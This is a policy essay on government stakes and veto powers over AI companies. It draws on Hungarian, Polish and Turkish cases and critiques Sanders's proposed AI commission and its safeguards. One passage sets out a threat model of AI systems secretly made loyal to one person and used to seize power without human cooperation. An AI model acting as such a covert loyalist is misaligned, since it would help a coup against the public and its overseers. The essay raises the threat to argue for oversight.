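A new president could not lawfully act against an independent body on the first day. Over the next three months, the outcome would depend on the size of the new majority. Tisza recovered the Hungarian foundations' shares in less than five months because it could change the constitution. Tusk could not change Poland's constitution, and the National Media Council still existed three years after he took office.

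An American president would usually be closer to Tusk's position. Abolishing the body would take an act of Congress, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. The president might instead dismiss the members and let them sue. The Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal, so the members could lose. Hungary's trustees were safer because they ran foundations outside the government and no minister could remove them.

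Sanders's commission shows what can go wrong over a full term, although it would control votes and board seats as well as block decisions. Its members would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. If they all took office in January 2030 and the other party won the presidency in 2032, the previous president's appointees would go on choosing directors at every large American AI company for the first two years of the new president's term. All seven terms would then end together, because the bill does not stagger them, and the new president could replace the whole commission.

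The rules for choosing commissioners would not require the two parties to agree on nominees. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says nominees would come from a list of bipartisan names provided by Congress. But under the bill's text, the Senate majority leader draws up the lists for four seats and the Speaker of the House draws up the lists for the other three. For five of the seats, they must consult senior committee members from both parties but need not follow their advice. For the chair and vice-chair, they need not consult anyone.

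No more than four commissioners may belong to one party. A party that controlled both chambers could take those four seats and offer the rest to friendly independents. If different parties controlled the Senate and the presidency, the majority leader could leave seats empty by not submitting a list, because the bill sets a deadline only for the president.

The bill bars people who worked for an AI company in the previous two years, but its qualifications do not exclude politicians. Its pay rules cover commissioners who are not federal officials, which implies that some commissioners could be. János Lázár chaired a Hungarian foundation while he was a minister, and this commission could also have members who hold government office.

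Staggering members' terms and barring politicians from the body would deal with much of this, but the body could still obstruct a policy that voters had just chosen. Polish ministers made that complaint about the broadcasting regulator, and Fidesz would make it about Tisza's directors at Hungary's development bank if Fidesz won the next election.

### Where the comparison fails

The three countries provide much better evidence about shares than about vetoes. Nearly all the documented harm came from appointing people and directing money. This doesn't show that vetoes are harmless, because none of these governments held a veto over something as routine and profitable as releasing a product.

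There are also few AI developers. The Polish state had stakes in 349 companies, but *Gazeta Wyborcza* and TVN stayed outside the government's control, so Poles who distrusted TVP had alternatives. Sanders's commission would own half of every large American AI company. The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, warns that government directors with identical goals would make competitors behave alike. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this. Users could still switch to a foreign developer or a small American one. With so few large companies, journalists and courts could watch each of them more closely than anyone watched the companies in which the Polish state had stakes.

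An AI developer's customers include the government itself, whereas Orlen sells mostly to others. A ministry that both buys a company's models and votes its shares can reward managers with contracts as well as jobs. It can also punish a developer in which it has no shares by buying elsewhere, much as MVM moved its customers' payments out of MBH Bank. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that a government cannot credibly act as "shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority" without clear separation between those roles. The Intel stake already gives the administration a financial reason to favour Intel over rival chipmakers.

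An AI developer's dependence on its researchers may give it some protection that an oil company lacks. A new chief executive who drove them away could lose the ability to build the next model, whereas an oil company can keep refining after a purge of its managers. But the existing models and data centres would remain, and a party trying to win the next election might not need a newer model.

American institutions have so far been stronger than Turkey's or Hungary's. A policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told CBS News that the Democratic Congress will definitely look into the administration's stakes in 2027. Congressional scrutiny is a real check, but it would come more than a year after the Intel purchase.

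### The case against a state stake

R Street, another free-market think tank, argues that even a small state shareholding tends to become a means of control, and it gives three European examples:

- Germany kept a large stake in Deutsche Telekom after privatising it in 1996. The company lobbied for rules that protected its old copper network, and German broadband fell behind that of other European countries.
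- When delays to the A380 airliner forced Airbus to restructure, the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over which country's factories would lose jobs.
- In 2015 France spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in Renault from 15% to almost 20%. It used the extra votes to defeat a proposal, backed by Renault's board, that would have denied long-term shareholders such as the state double voting rights.

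These examples show that governments in healthy democracies also use shares for political ends, but they are weaker evidence that state ownership ruins companies. Airbus became a serious competitor to Boeing, as R Street acknowledges, and Deutsche Telekom might have defended its copper network under any owner. R Street also uses "golden share" for minority stakes in general. But France had to buy more shares to defeat the Renault proposal, and it did so with ordinary votes, so the case is little guide to how a state would act if it could only refuse consent to a few listed decisions.

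R Street's argument about AI itself is stronger. People form beliefs from what an AI assistant tells them, so political pressure on its developer can affect what the public believes. R Street fears that model outputs and content policies would change to suit the president, and points out that the administration has already used its special share in U.S. Steel to keep an Illinois plant open. TVP and Polska Press are better evidence for this fear than Renault is. But presidents can also pressure developers without owning shares, so keeping the state out of the company would remove only some of the danger.

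### The case for a public check

Sanders argues that a handful of company owners should not decide the future of AI without democratic input. Unlike a chief executive, a government that misuses a state shareholding can be voted out. The Hungarian handover partly supports his argument, because Magyar's ministers gained control of the state companies but not of Lőrinc Mészáros's bank. If a ruling party's allies privately owned the leading AI developer, the next government might have just as little influence over it.

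Kalash argues, more modestly, that companies that depend on public contracts, computing power or energy should give the public something in return, and that a small stake without control could make people trust them more. He also warns that companies might offer shares in exchange for lenient treatment. A government that owned 5% of OpenAI would lose money if its own regulators fined the company.

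The strongest reason for public oversight is the risk that AI could help someone seize power. Tom Davidson and colleagues argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power illegally have always needed the cooperation of others, including soldiers and officials who may refuse. AI systems that could do those people's work would remove that obstacle, particularly if their developers secretly made them loyal to one person. A company's leaders might try to seize power this way, so someone outside the company should be able to inspect its models and stop it from deploying them.

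The argument concerns future systems, and it applies to governments too, because heads of state are among the people who might attempt such a seizure. A president who could choose the developer's chief executive would be much better placed to get a loyal system than one who could only block a release. People who fear company owners and people who fear the next president could therefore agree to let the government inspect and block releases but not choose the chief executive.

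They would still disagree about whether the power to refuse is too dangerous. A president planning to use a loyal model could block its competitors. The safeguards on a veto therefore matter more than the size of the state's shareholding.

### Which safeguards would survive a handover

Of the safeguards, the cases most strongly support denying the state appointment rights. Kalash proposes that a separate fund hold any shares, that the law cap or suspend their votes, and that the state either take no board seats or give them to independent people with a narrow financial mandate. Sanders's bill does the opposite. Critics told TAG24 that Norway's fund, which Sanders cites as a model, holds no more than 10% of any listed company.

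The ban would also have to cover vetoes over appointments, because MOL's special share mainly lets the government block directors the board does not want. No ban can stop a president from calling a board, as Trump reportedly did at Nvidia, but the law could require officials to publish any contact with a developer about who should run it.

**Listed grounds.** A short list of reasons for refusal would stop a minister from vetoing a release merely because the company had offended the president. The grounds need to be specific, because "public safety" or "worker welfare" could justify almost any decision about AI. The legal requirement of three years' managerial experience did not keep Małgorzata Sadurska off PZU's board. A list can also leave out something important, as Polish competition law left press freedom out of the Polska Press decision. A better ground would be a measured result, such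 as a model's performance on a published test of its ability to help with cyberattacks. Someone other than the minister should choose the test.

Outsiders need the reasons for each decision to tell whether ministers of different parties treat similar companies alike. Sanders's commission would publish its votes every quarter but would not have to explain each one. A bare statement reveals little. Nvidia's board, for example, announced that government input had satisfied it that Huang's return posed no national security risk, but it did not identify the officials or the information behind that assurance, as Mollman reported in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. Officials will often say that an AI decision must stay secret for security reasons, and sometimes they will be right. An opposition-led committee of Congress could then read the full reasons in private.

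**Court review.** Polish and Turkish judges intervened in the Polska Press and Turkcell cases only after the buyers had taken control. An AI developer would need a faster ruling, because a model that waits a year for a judgment may be obsolete by the time the company wins. A refusal could lapse after 30 days unless a court confirmed it. A slow court could then allow the release of a dangerous model, so a judge should also be able to extend the refusal briefly while the case continues. Sanders's bill would instead protect board decisions from legal challenge on the ground that they advanced the commission's goals.

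A veto could require cross-party consent. If five of seven members had to agree, a party with four would need at least one vote from outside. A similar rule makes the Polish broadcasting regulator's decisions against TVP harder to dismiss as partisan. But an ordinary act of parliament was enough to end the Polish regions' veto over the managers of the environment funds. The rule would therefore belong in a law that one party cannot easily change alone. In the United States, the filibuster provides some of that protection, as long as the Senate keeps it.

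The main drawback of requiring cross-party support for a veto is deadlock. An opposition that wanted to embarrass the government, or that took donations from the developer, could block a justified veto. In an emergency, a minister might be able to impose a veto alone, but it would end after two weeks unless it won cross-party support.

Temporary powers tend to last when nobody sets an end date, as happened with TVP's long liquidation. An AI veto should therefore end on a fixed date unless Congress renews it.

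The veto's expiry date would affect which party could renew it. If the veto expired just before an election, the outgoing party could renew it in the hope of using it. If it expired six months after an inauguration, the new president's party could renew its own power, unless renewal required votes from both parties. Each party would then have to decide whether it still wanted the veto to exist when the other might soon hold it. The opposition could let the veto lapse just as models became more dangerous, a risk that comes with not trusting any future government with it indefinitely.
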